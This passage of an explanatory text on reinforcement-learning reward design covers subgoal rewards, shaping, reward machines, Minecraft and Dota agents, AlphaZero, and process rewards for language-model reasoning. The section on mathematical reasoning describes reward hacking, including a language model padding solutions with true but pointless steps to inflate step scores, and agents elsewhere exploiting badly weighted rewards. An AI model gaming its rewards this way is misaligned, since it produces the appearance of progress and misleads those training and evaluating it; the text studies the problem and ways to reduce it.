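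Another option is to rank policies before writing any rewards. Zhou, Raman and colleagues do this in *Tiered Reward* for tasks where the agent has to reach desirable states and avoid undesirable ones. They start from a partial ordering of policies that settles some of the trade-offs, then propose a family of rewards. The designer has to agree with that ordering, and because it is partial, some pairs of policies remain unranked.

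### Using potentials

If potentials are properly reset at the end of each episode, the detour has no advantage, and neither does hoarding wood if the original reward is only for the finished tools. Badly chosen potential values can still slow learning. If holding wood has a potential of 5 and having a table has a potential of 3, the agent gets a negative shaping reward when it builds the table, which could discourage an untrained agent from taking a necessary step.

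A potential can't resolve a conflict between things the designer really cares about, because it leaves their relative importance as it was in the original reward. If she put the penalty for a collision into a potential, a fully trained car would be no better at avoiding collisions than one trained without the penalty. She has to put the penalty in the original reward and choose its size.

Knox and colleagues advise designers to write the true reward and the shaping reward separately, and to report the return under both. Of the ten publications they examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated the two rewards.

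## What does it cost to specify subgoals by hand?

Flags, potentials and separate scores all make subgoal rewards safer, but they also give the designer more to write. She has to find the subgoals, build a detector for each one, set the rewards, test the result for exploits, and then repeat much of this for the next task.

Specifying subgoals by hand takes little work in the key-door-exit grid. The subgoals follow from the puzzle's rules, each detector is a line of code, and the designer has only two reward values to choose. An agent also trains quickly enough for the designer to check what it learns. A larger grid of the same kind needs almost no new work.

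On harder tasks, testing can take more resources than any other part, because the designer usually has to train an agent to see how a set of subgoal rewards affects its behavior. To try every combination of three sizes for each of ten rewards, she needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 training runs. Changing one reward at a time takes only 21 runs, but it misses any problem that appears only when two rewards change together.

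### How the list grows

When the agent can reach k subgoals in any order, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of completed subgoals, because each subgoal is either complete or not. The agent can complete all of them in k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 different orders.

| Subgoals | Sets of completed subgoals | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

With a plain checklist of ten subgoals, the designer writes ten detectors and ten rewards, and doesn't have to describe the 1,024 possible combinations of completed subgoals. This works as long as the reward for each subgoal doesn't depend on which others the agent has completed.

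The number of rewards a designer must specify can grow quickly if the right reward for a subgoal, such as making a new tool, depends on which other subgoals the agent has already completed. With k subgoals, there are k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways to combine a next subgoal with a set of completed ones, which is 80 for five subgoals and 5,120 for ten. In the worst case, the designer needs a separate reward for each combination.

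The designer has fewer rewards to specify when the subgoals have a single fixed order. *Exploration via Sample-Efficient Subgoal Design* (Wang, Poloczek and Jiang, 2019) uses a grid with a key and a door, and counts how many subgoals the agent has reached. Only the next subgoal carries a reward, so the designer needs just one reward per subgoal, even if its size depends on what came before.

Many tasks fall somewhere in between. If a robot has to pack five items before it labels five boxes, but can work through each group in any order, there are 63 possible sets of completed subgoals and 14,400 possible orders. The designer can specify all of them with one extra rule, "no labels until everything is packed". A less regular task with ten subgoals could need a separate rule for many of its 45 pairs.

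Alternatives cause similar problems, except in simple cases such as two keys that work equally well, where "the agent picks up a key" is still one item on the checklist. In the maze with three routes, agents with a small exit reward took a longer route because every key and door gave a reward. To reward the doors on only one route, the designer would have to record which route the agent had chosen. Three alternatives at each of five stages make 3⁵ = 243 routes. A checklist of 15 items covers them only if the value of each alternative doesn't depend on earlier choices.

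### Opening a cabinet door

Detectors and payments can differ a great deal in cost. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, compared the two on ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks whose designers had already written detailed rewards by hand. In one task, a robot has to open a cabinet door. The terms of the hand-written reward are:

- the distance from the robot's hand to the door handle
- the distance from the point between its fingertips to the surface of the handle
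- the difference between the gripper's angle and a set of hand-designed grasping angles
- the speed of the robot's joints
- the speed of the handle, and separately how fast it rotates
- how far the door has opened, and how fast it is opening
- several yes-or-no tests of which stage the robot has reached

The reward code is over 100 lines long and has more than 20 numbers to tune. ManiSkill reports that the reward took its designers over a month.

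One of those numbers shows what the tuning involves. While the door is opening, the robot gets a reward of up to 1.5 for the door's speed. This reward stops when the door is open far enough, so the designers add 1.5 to the 2 points the robot gets for reaching the next stage. Without the added 1.5, most of the 2-point increase would disappear, and the robot might stay in the earlier stage, as the Lego arm did when it held on to its brick.

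The alternative needs only two new yes-or-no tests, whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open enough. The task's success check supplies a third, whether the door has stopped moving. The tests take seven lines of code and have one number to tune.

Cheap detectors did not make a good reward by themselves, though. When Mu and colleagues simply paid the robot k for every step in stage k, it had limited success within the training budget. They therefore used the tests to train a denser reward. For each stage, a small neural network, D_k, learns to distinguish attempts that got past stage k from attempts that didn't. The reward for arriving in state s' in stage k is then

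R(s') = k + ⅓ tanh(D_k(s'))

The tanh function keeps the network's contribution between −⅓ and ⅓. The reward per step is therefore between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2, so a later stage always gives a higher reward than an earlier one.

Mu and colleagues trained these networks on one set of objects and used the resulting reward to train new agents on different objects. For picking up and placing objects, and for turning on taps, the new agents did about as well as agents with the hand-written reward. The paper doesn't claim this for the cabinet door, though the learned reward was still better there than rewarding stages alone. The large saving in code on the cabinet door task therefore came with some loss in performance.

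The line count also leaves out some of the work. The seven lines rely on a ready-made function that detects a grasp in the simulator, while a real robot would need something like touch sensors or a camera. The experiments also used 200 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors, all from an agent already trained to do it. The method can run without demonstrations, but the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done on this task without them.

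The number of stages mattered more than their exact definitions. In the pick-and-place task, new agents learned more slowly with a two-stage reward than with a three-stage one, and a one-stage reward failed. Counting an object as placed when it was within 5 or 10 centimetres of its target, instead of 2.5, made little difference, though the test for final success stayed the same. A designer who can list the right stages may therefore not need to define each one very precisely.

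Even a sensible list of subgoals may describe only one way of doing the task. Mu and colleagues left out cabinets with a single door because a robot can learn, from the success reward alone, to open them by kicking the side. A list that starts with grasping the handle would not include that solution.

### Twenty payments for Dota 2

OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, shows how much work can go into the payments when the detectors are easy. The game already keeps track of gold, health and buildings. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 20 payments besides the 5 for winning. Apart from the payments for gold, experience and buildings, they include:

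| Event | Payment |
|---|---|
| The hero dies | −1 |
| The team's courier dies | −2 |
| The hero kills an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| The hero lands the final blow on a minor unit | −0.16 |
| The hero's health changes | 2 × the change in a health score from 0 to 1 |
| The hero spends a second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

The designers penalized the agent for killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, which they rewarded separately, and they thought the total reward was too high. They penalized a final blow for the same reason, which reduced its total reward to about 0.4.

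Health has its own formula, (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2, where x is the fraction of health that remains. The score is about 0.72 at half health. The health reward is twice this score, so the agent loses 0.56 when it falls from full to half health and 1.44 when it falls from half to zero.

Berner and colleagues then adjusted these rewards in three ways. They subtracted the average reward of the enemy team, because one side's gain is the other's loss. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because stronger heroes collect rewards faster late in the game. After 45 minutes, about the length of a full game, these rewards are a tenth of their original size. Finally, they made the five heroes share their rewards, and increased the shared fraction from 0.3 to 1 as training went on.

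Although the reward was detailed, Berner and colleagues did little tuning. They wrote it once, at the start of the project, based on what team members knew about the game, and made minor changes for new versions of the game. They had little choice, since the agent trained for ten months and even four variants of such a run would have been too expensive. The reward resembles potential-based shaping, but they say the guarantees of that method don't apply.

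They also trained a smaller agent with a reward only for winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 100, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. The win-or-loss agent needed far more training to reach a given level than a comparable agent with all the subgoal rewards, and it seemed weaker early in the game.

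The win-or-loss agent also had a much longer horizon, an hour instead of three minutes, so the reward wasn't the only difference. Still, the agent learned to play reasonably well without the hand-set rewards, so they weren't essential for that. They saved training time, which mattered a lot in a project of this size. The experiment doesn't show whether win-or-loss training could eventually have produced a champion.

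### Trial and error

Most designers tune their rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. This agrees with what Knox and colleagues heard from researchers who work on driving.

To see how well this works, the study gave 30 experts a small puzzle called Hungry Thirsty. The agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

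In a study by Booth and colleagues, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they intended. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

For example, suppose the food is six steps from the water, and a designer pays 1 when the agent is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. Each number looks sensible. But an agent that stands at the water and drinks at every step averages about

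0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35

per step. A successful trip to the food earns about 3 on the way there, 10 while the agent eats and −6 on the way back, which is 7 in 22 steps, or 0.32 per step. The agent also gets thirsty on the way in nearly half of its trips, so it does better by staying at the water and never eating.

Another problem was overfitting, which affected 68% of the experts. A reward function overfits if it beats some alternative with the algorithm and settings the designer tested, but does worse than that alternative over a wider range of them. A designer who tests with only one algorithm can't see this.

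Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting computationally, with 5,196 reward functions for the same puzzle. They varied the discount factor, the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) and the algorithm. In every comparison, some reward functions did well in one setting and badly in another, and rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. They suggest that the same problem may limit Sowerby and colleagues' findings on fast-learning rewards, which came mostly from one algorithm with fixed settings.

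A designer who switches to a better algorithm may therefore have to tune the reward again. Comparisons between algorithms are also less reliable, because the reward may suit the one its designer used. The percentages may not carry over to the experts' own projects, where they might have taken more care, but most real tasks have more than four numbers to set.

### Subgoals as a machine

Some of this work follows a fixed pattern, so a program can do it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write a reward as a finite-state machine, a list of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. For the key-door-exit task, the machine could be:

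| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no key yet | Picks up the key | u₁ | 2 |
| u₁, key collected | Opens the door | u₂ | 2 |
| u₂, door open | Reaches the exit | End | 10 |

On all other steps, the stage stays the same and the reward is zero. Formally, the machine has a set of stages U, a starting stage u₀, a set of final stages F and two functions, δ_u and δ_r. Where σ is the set of events on the latest step, δ_u(u, σ) gives the next stage and δ_r(u, σ) gives the reward. A labelling function L(s, a, s') supplies σ, so it contains all the detectors. The agent chooses its actions based on both s and u.

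The machine replaces the flags, so the designer doesn't need to write extra code to stop the agent from collecting the key reward repeatedly. If the agent drops the key and picks it up again, L outputs the same event as before, but the machine is in stage u₁, where that event earns no reward.

She can also let a program calculate the subgoal payments. Suppose she pays only the 10 for the exit. Toro Icarte and colleagues run value iteration on the machine alone, as if each change of stage took one step. With γ = 0.9, the three stages have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. They then use the negatives of these values as potentials, and the final stage has a potential of zero. Here are the resulting shaping rewards, next to those with the opposite sign:

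| Step | Potential = −value | Potential = value |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in u₀ | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Picks up the key | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in u₁ | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Opens the door | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in u₂ | 1 | −1 |
| Reaches the exit | 10 | −10 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues say that the minus sign encourages the agent to move on to later stages. In this example, waiting does give a larger reward in each new stage, but the steps that make progress give none, so a new agent could at first learn to avoid them. With the opposite sign, waiting is penalized and progress isn't, which looks like better guidance for a new agent. The best policies are the same with either sign.

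The calculation also ignores distance, because the machine contains only stages. On the 14-step route with a reward only for the exit, the true values are 2.5 at the start, 4.3 after the key and 6.6 after the door, so the gaps between stages are much larger than the calculated ones.

The machine also lets the agent reuse experience. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. If the agent wanders into the office without coffee, the program also computes what would have happened if the agent had been carrying it, and the agent learns the way to the office from that. Tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with this method. The method helps little in the key-door-exit grid, where the state already includes the key and the door.

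With a reward machine, the number of stages still doubles with each unordered subgoal. If the agent has to fetch coffee and mail in either order, the machine needs four stages before the end: neither, coffee only, mail only, and both. Ten unordered subgoals would need 1,024 stages, so a checklist is much shorter to write. A reward machine also can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a square.

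The designer still has to choose the events, build detectors for them and set the reward for the task itself. She also has to test the result, because a machine with a faulty detector moves to the next stage at the wrong time.

### Reusing the work on the next task

A designer can also write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and let a program translate them into the machine. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, tested this on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Their rule required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could only move the paddle and one that could also fire at the bricks both learned to follow the same rule.

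With the rule, they didn't have to design a new reward for the second agent, but they still needed a detector for every brick and had to set the reward for following the rule by hand. In another example, a robot waiter must not serve alcohol to minors. Its sensors can't identify the guests, so the rule needs a separate source for their identities and ages. Combining several rules also brings back the growth in combinations, since five rules with four stages each have up to 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of stages, and the agent has to take its stage in all five rules into account.

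*Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) reuses more of the designer's work. An expert writes a simplified model of a whole family of tasks, and a planning program uses it to produce subgoals and potentials for each new layout. One task, delivering an object to a goal, has 107,520 possible arrangements of objects, far too many to write subgoals for each by hand.

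The expert now has to make sure the model is correct. In Jewett and Saisubramanian's version of the key-and-door puzzle, the agent moves smoothly instead of from square to square, and the model divides the floor into cells. A door is thinner than a cell, so a simple model wouldn't show which side of a locked door the agent was on, and the planner could give the agent an impossible subgoal. They fixed this by assigning the space on either side of the door to the neighbouring cells.

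The level of detail also has to suit the task. A second model described only rooms, doors and which objects were near each other. It worked well for the key-and-door puzzle but poorly for a maze and a lava field, because each was a single room and the planner could produce almost no intermediate steps.

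## Why do hand-written subgoals fail on open-ended tasks?

Jewett and Saisubramanian could repair their model of the key-and-door puzzle because they knew what a correct route looked like. On an open-ended task, the designer has no such route to check her subgoals against. For example, she can list the parts of an ordinary house, but a longer list won't necessarily lead an agent to build a more attractive house.

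### Four conditions

Hand-written subgoal rewards work well under four conditions:

- The designer knows the useful subgoals before training starts.
- She can build a detector for each of them.
- Good solutions pass through them.
- She can weigh their payments against the final result, so that a worse result never earns more than a better one.

The key-door-exit grid meets all four. Here is how three open-ended tasks compare:

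| Condition | Build an attractive house | Write a useful program | Do original research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals known in advance | Walls, a roof and a door, but not what will make the house attractive | Code that runs, but not which features people will want | Reading, experiments and writing, but not the new idea |
| Detectors | Easy for walls, hard for style | Easy for passing a test, hard for usefulness | Easy for running an experiment, hard for a result that is both new and correct |
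| Good solutions pass through them | A dome has no separate walls and roof | Sometimes the best change is to delete code | Some discoveries need no experiment |
| Payments weighed against the result | Nobody knows how many windows a better style is worth | More features can make a program harder to use | Ten small findings may matter less than one large one |

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 each for walls, a roof, a door, a window and a chimney, and a judge adds a score from 0 to 10 for the finished house. A dull house with all five features and a score of 4 gets a total reward of 9. A beautiful dome with only a door and a window, and a score of 6, gets 8, so the agent learns to build the dull house. Dividing the five feature rewards by 100 would solve this problem, but only because the judge's score would then outweigh them. Without a judge, the five features are the entire reward,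 so the dull house gets the highest reward possible.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help here, because nobody has written the original reward that it is meant to protect.

Programming tasks vary in how open-ended they are. A short test can check whether a program sorts a list of numbers, whatever method it uses. A useful program has to suit its users, who may discover what they want only after they have tried it. Subgoals are even harder to write for research, because a designer who could list the ones that lead to a discovery would already know much of the discovery. Rewarding activities such as reading papers and running experiments would also reward bad research, which includes the same activities.

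### Twelve payments on the way to a diamond

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build things out of blocks. The game generates a vast new landscape for each world, and players can pursue almost any goal they like. From 2019 to 2021, the MineRL Diamond competitions set one goal, which was to train an agent to obtain a diamond. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, list the payments, each of which an agent could earn once per episode:

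| Item | Payment | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The task meets all four conditions. The game's rules fix most of the chain. For example, an agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone. The agent's inventory shows which items it has, so the detectors are simple. The usual route to a diamond passes through every item on the list, although there are small shortcuts, such as getting sticks by breaking leaves. The reward for the diamond is nearly twice the total for the other eleven items.

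The organisers deliberately made the rewards rise steeply so that an agent closer to finding a diamond would rank higher, even if it succeeded less often. An agent that always makes a crafting table and then stops scores 11 per episode. One that reaches the iron pickaxe in a tenth of its episodes, and gets nothing in the rest, averages about 55.

Even with this list, the task was very hard. In the first competition, teams could use recordings of human play but had only 8 million steps to train their agents. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond, although the best team came within an item or two of it.

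In 2021, the best agent under similar restrictions averaged 77 points out of a possible 1,571. An easier track allowed any method, and its winning agent found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. Its team had given it 20 ready-made actions, a more elaborate reward and far more training.

Kanervisto and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to steps that are both rare and complicated. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent must craft a table, put it down, look at it and then choose the right crafting action. It needs to do this only once per episode, so it gets little practice. Many agents in the restricted track got stuck there, although a programmer could handle the crafting action with a single if-then statement.

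OpenAI's agents faced a harder version of the problem because they played with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second. To collect one log, an agent already facing a tree has to attack it for 60 consecutive actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that a random agent has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion. Subgoal rewards help little when the agent almost never reaches the first subgoal. An agent trained from scratch earned almost no reward, even though every item on the way carried one.

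Baker and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then trained it further on videos of the early game. After that they used reinforcement learning, with higher payments for items near the end of the chain. The table shows how often the agent obtained three of the items in ten-minute episodes, and how often human players did when they had the same goal:

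| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The training needed both imitation and subgoal rewards. The agents that only imitated people got no further than stone tools, and the agent trained only with the rewards hardly ever received one.

A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, an algorithm that found diamonds without any human recordings. It learns a model of the game and practises inside that model. However, the researchers simplified the controls for breaking blocks so the agent didn't have to hold a key down for so long. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, while the other algorithms they tested got no further than the iron pickaxe.

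DreamerV3 still relied on the list of items. In its Minecraft setup, according to *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), the agent gets 1 for each of twelve milestones, including the diamond. The discount factor shows how much this matters. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or 24,000 steps. With the discount factor of 0.997 that Hafner and colleagues used, a reward that far away is worth

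0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

of its original size. If only the diamond carried a reward, an agent at the start would have practically nothing to aim for.

Finding one diamond during training also doesn't mean an agent can find them reliably. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the task only occasionally, which is compatible with every agent having succeeded at least once. The milestones remain useful for newer systems. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns from recorded play and takes its yes-or-no rewards from events already in OpenAI's recordings, so the detectors required almost no extra work.

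### A village house in the same game

The same group also ran a competition called BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks). In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed four Minecraft tasks with written instructions and no reward function. Agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen for a pair of animals, and build a house in a village.

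*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) gives the official instructions for the house-building task. The agent should build the house in the style of the village, in an appropriate location, and without harming the village. It starts with the materials it needs, so it can skip most of the gathering and crafting that take up much of the diamond task.

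The organisers of the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition deliberately left out the reward function. They chose tasks that involve ideas a program can't easily recognise, to imitate real situations where reward functions are "too hard to write down" (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). If the task is to build a house, a program could check that the agent had placed a door and enclosed a space, but it would be much harder to write one that decides whether the house suits its surroundings.

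People judged the results instead, by watching videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and choosing the better agent. The organisers then used the TrueSkill rating system to turn thousands of these choices into scores. *BEDD* (2023) records that in the 2022 competition, judges of the house task said which house had the better location, looked more like a house, matched the village better and was better-looking. The judging took about 274 hours of people's time.

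In 2021, nobody made much progress on the house. All the entries scored between −0.12 and 0.18, and the example agent that the organisers had provided was among them. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report a wider spread in 2022:

| Builder | Score on the house task |
|---|---|
| Random actions | −1.16 |
| The organisers' example agent | −0.42 |
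| Second-best team | 0.04 |
| Best team | 1.11 |
| Two expert human players | 2.28 and 2.34 |

The best team, GoUp, divided each task into stages. Its agents walked around, searched for a target such as a cave, and then did whatever the task required. The team wrote scripts for the parts it could describe and trained models for the rest. So it can be useful to list some of the stages of building a house by hand. But GoUp used its list to program the agents' behaviour rather than to reward it, and human judges still decided whether the houses were good.

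People mostly agree on what a cave is, so the difficulty in the cave task is writing code that recognises one from an image. The winning team of 2021 trained a classifier on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise caves, water, animals and other features. This took a lot of work but produced a usable detector. In the house task, by contrast, no number of labelled images would have let the team specify in advance what every attractive house looks like.

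A task can have a fixed list of stages even in an open-ended world. Baker and colleagues call Minecraft "fairly open-ended" because it offers so many things to do, but that describes the world, not every task in it. Getting a diamond and building a house involve the same kinds of landscape, blocks and movements, yet a designer can write down a sensible reward for the diamond and not for the house.

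### Go has a clear winner but no clear subgoals

Go has a precise goal but no obvious subgoals, and Zhai and colleagues leave it outside their assumptions. A designer could reward an agent for capturing stones or surrounding territory, both of which would be easy to detect. But strong players sometimes give up stones for a better position elsewhere, and the value of capturing a group can vary greatly from game to game.

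AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned Go without hand-written subgoal rewards. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in their 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. It started from random play, with only the rules of the game, and improved by playing against itself. The result of each game was its only reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

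AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. One, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The other, v, predicts the result of the game. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, using p and v to decide which ones to examine. The search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

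(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

for the positions in that game, plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term pushes the prediction towards the actual result, and the second pushes the network's move probabilities towards those from the search.

If a player wins 70% of the games that pass through similar positions and loses the rest, AlphaZero's value estimate v for those positions moves towards 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. AlphaZero therefore learns to estimate progress at every move, as a designer would want from subgoal rewards, without anyone having to define progress.

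Two features of Go make this possible. A game nearly always has a winner, so even two random players generate useful rewards from the first game. The agent looking for a diamond can play for a very long time without getting any reward. AlphaZero also knows the exact rules, so it can search ahead and predict the result of each move correctly. A house-building agent can practise just as often, but the game gives no reward for building a better house.

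A list of subgoals from Go experts might also have ruled out good moves. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo was an earlier DeepMind program that, unlike AlphaZero, had learned partly from human games. The move surprised experts and turned out to be pivotal. The researchers place it at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, with the flipped Lego brick at the other, and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad ones. In Go, playing enough games from the position can provide one, but somebody has to look at the house to judge whether it is good.

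### Rewards for steps in mathematical reasoning

In many mathematical problems, as in Go, a program can check the final result, but good solutions use different methods. To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a student can factorise it, use the quadratic formula, or try small numbers until 2 and 3 work. A reward for factorising gives no credit for using either of the other two methods.

Language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers have tried to reward the individual steps. The usual detector is a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this while it was developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. In its paper on the model, it lists the approach among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

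- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Labels from other models may not be good enough, and people can't label steps on the scale required.
- A model that scores the steps leads to reward hacking, in which the agent exploits errors in the scores. Retraining that model takes more resources and complicates the whole process.

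DeepSeek instead trained its model on reasoning problems mainly with rewards for correct final answers, plus a reward for using the required format. It still found process reward models useful for choosing among several finished answers and for guiding a search, and it cautioned that its failures didn't prove the approach unworkable. The paper gives little detail about these attempts, so they show only what one company found worthwhile.

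Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.1 for each correct step and 1 for a correct answer. A correct five-step solution earns 1.5, but twenty true, pointless statements followed by a wrong answer earn 2. This is the same reward hacking as the loop in the key-and-door grid, except that here the agent can always generate another true statement.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace reward hacking to the way reinforcement learning adds rewards together. They replace the sum of future step scores with the lowest one. If a solution has steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, adding ten easy steps at 0.9 raises the sum from 1.9 to 10.9, but the minimum stays at 0.2. In their experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum did about as well as training with rewards for correct final answers. Like the 2026 video-editing experiment,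 this supports DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking, but it also suggests that changing how step scores are combined can reduce it.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reduce the cost of labelling by training the scoring model only on whether final answers were correct. They use the model to score smaller parts of the solution and keep updating it while the agent learns. They report faster learning and better results than with rewards for final answers alone. Neither a person nor a program has to define a step, which answers some of DeepSeek's objections. But the intermediate rewards are learned, so the method is not evidence that people could write them by hand.

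In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek points out that checking only the final answer can miss faulty reasoning, and that a proof often has no final number to check. It therefore trained a model to grade complete proofs. The grader has to examine the reasoning, but it doesn't need a list of the steps a good proof should contain. Choosing which theorem is worth proving is harder still, because confirming that a proof is correct doesn't show that the result matters.

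### Can a partial list help?

Even an incomplete list of subgoals can be useful. For example, nearly every useful program has to run, and most houses need an entrance. Rewarding these subgoals could help an untrained agent through the first part of the task, provided the designer also rewards the final result.

In the five-stage task where an untrained agent passes each stage with probability 0.1, rewards for the first two stages reduce the expected number of episodes from 100,000 to about 1,020. The first two stages take 20 of these, and the last three take 1,000. That is about a hundred times faster, even though the designer defines no subgoals for the last three stages. Someone training an agent to write programs could likewise reward the first version that runs and rely on tests or users to evaluate the rest.

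A list of subgoals works much less well without a final reward. An agent rewarded for an enclosed space and a door has no reason to continue once it has built a box. The list also omits what distinguishes an attractive house from any other, so it can help the agent build a house but not a good one.

A partial list of subgoals can also do harm. If the designer rewards a chimney because most attractive houses in her examples had one, the agent will add chimneys to houses that look better without them. She should therefore reward only steps that are nearly unavoidable.

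### Can a person extend the list during training?

The designer could also start with a rough list of subgoals and revise it as she watches the agent. If it builds a dome she likes, she can add domes to the list. If it covers the walls in doors, she can reward only the first one. Peter Whidden made this kind of revision after his Pokémon agent kept lingering by animated water.

Shah and colleagues give a good argument for revising rewards. They say the basic problem is that an agent treats the reward function as the only source of truth about what it should do in every possible situation. They would prefer the agent to treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, and to allow that this evidence may be incomplete or wrong. Feedback during training can also reflect what the designer has learned about the task since writing the reward function.

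Watching an agent's training to catch problems takes a lot of time. OpenAI's Minecraft agent trained for about 1.3 million episodes of up to ten minutes each. If all of them ran to the full length, that would be about 217,000 hours of play, or almost 25 years. Watching just 1% of it at normal speed would take a person more than 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. They could watch only the episodes that earn the most reward or look unusual, but they would miss any problem that appeared only in the others.

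Revising the subgoals also depends on the agent producing something worth adding. If the agent gets no reward for early attempts at a dome, it may never build one for the designer to notice. And each change to the reward makes some of the agent's value estimates out of date, so it has to relearn part of the task.

The designer adds the dome because she can see that it is attractive, although nothing on her original list implied that it would be. By this stage, she is evaluating finished houses by her own judgement instead of by the list. Asking people to compare results or grade them with a rubric uses that judgement more directly.

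### Problems of cost and problems of principle

Enough time, money or computing power would remove some of these difficulties, but others would remain however long the designer worked on the list of subgoals before training.

| Difficulty | Example | Cost or principle |
|---|---|---|
| The list has too many items or combinations | A large crafting game | Cost |
| People recognise the subgoal but simple code doesn't | Finding a cave | Cost |
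| An untrained agent can't reach the first subgoal | Collecting a log with a mouse and keyboard | Cost |
| Checking each step takes too much expert time | Long mathematical solutions | Mostly cost |
| Good solutions take forms that nobody foresaw | Original research | Principle |
| The designer can't say in advance how much each part adds to the result | An attractive house | Principle |

The problems in principle come from fixing the list of subgoals in advance. The designer can list only the forms she has thought of, but an original result may take a different one. The value of a part can also depend on everything around it. A tall tower may improve one house and ruin another, so no single reward for towers is correct, and the designer can't work out the right reward for each house without imagining every house the agent might build.

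Go also lacks clear subgoals, but AlphaZero could learn to play it from the results of games alone. A lack of clear subgoals hinders learning most when the final result is also hard to measure.

A designer can make an open-ended task easier to reward by narrowing it. Instead of an attractive house, she could ask for a stone house with four walls, two windows and a door within five blocks of the village path. A program could check every part of that description, and an agent could probably learn to build the house. But she would have replaced "attractive" with a description of one particular house, so the agent would get no extra reward for building a more attractive one.

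## Can subgoals be found or judged without writing each one by hand?

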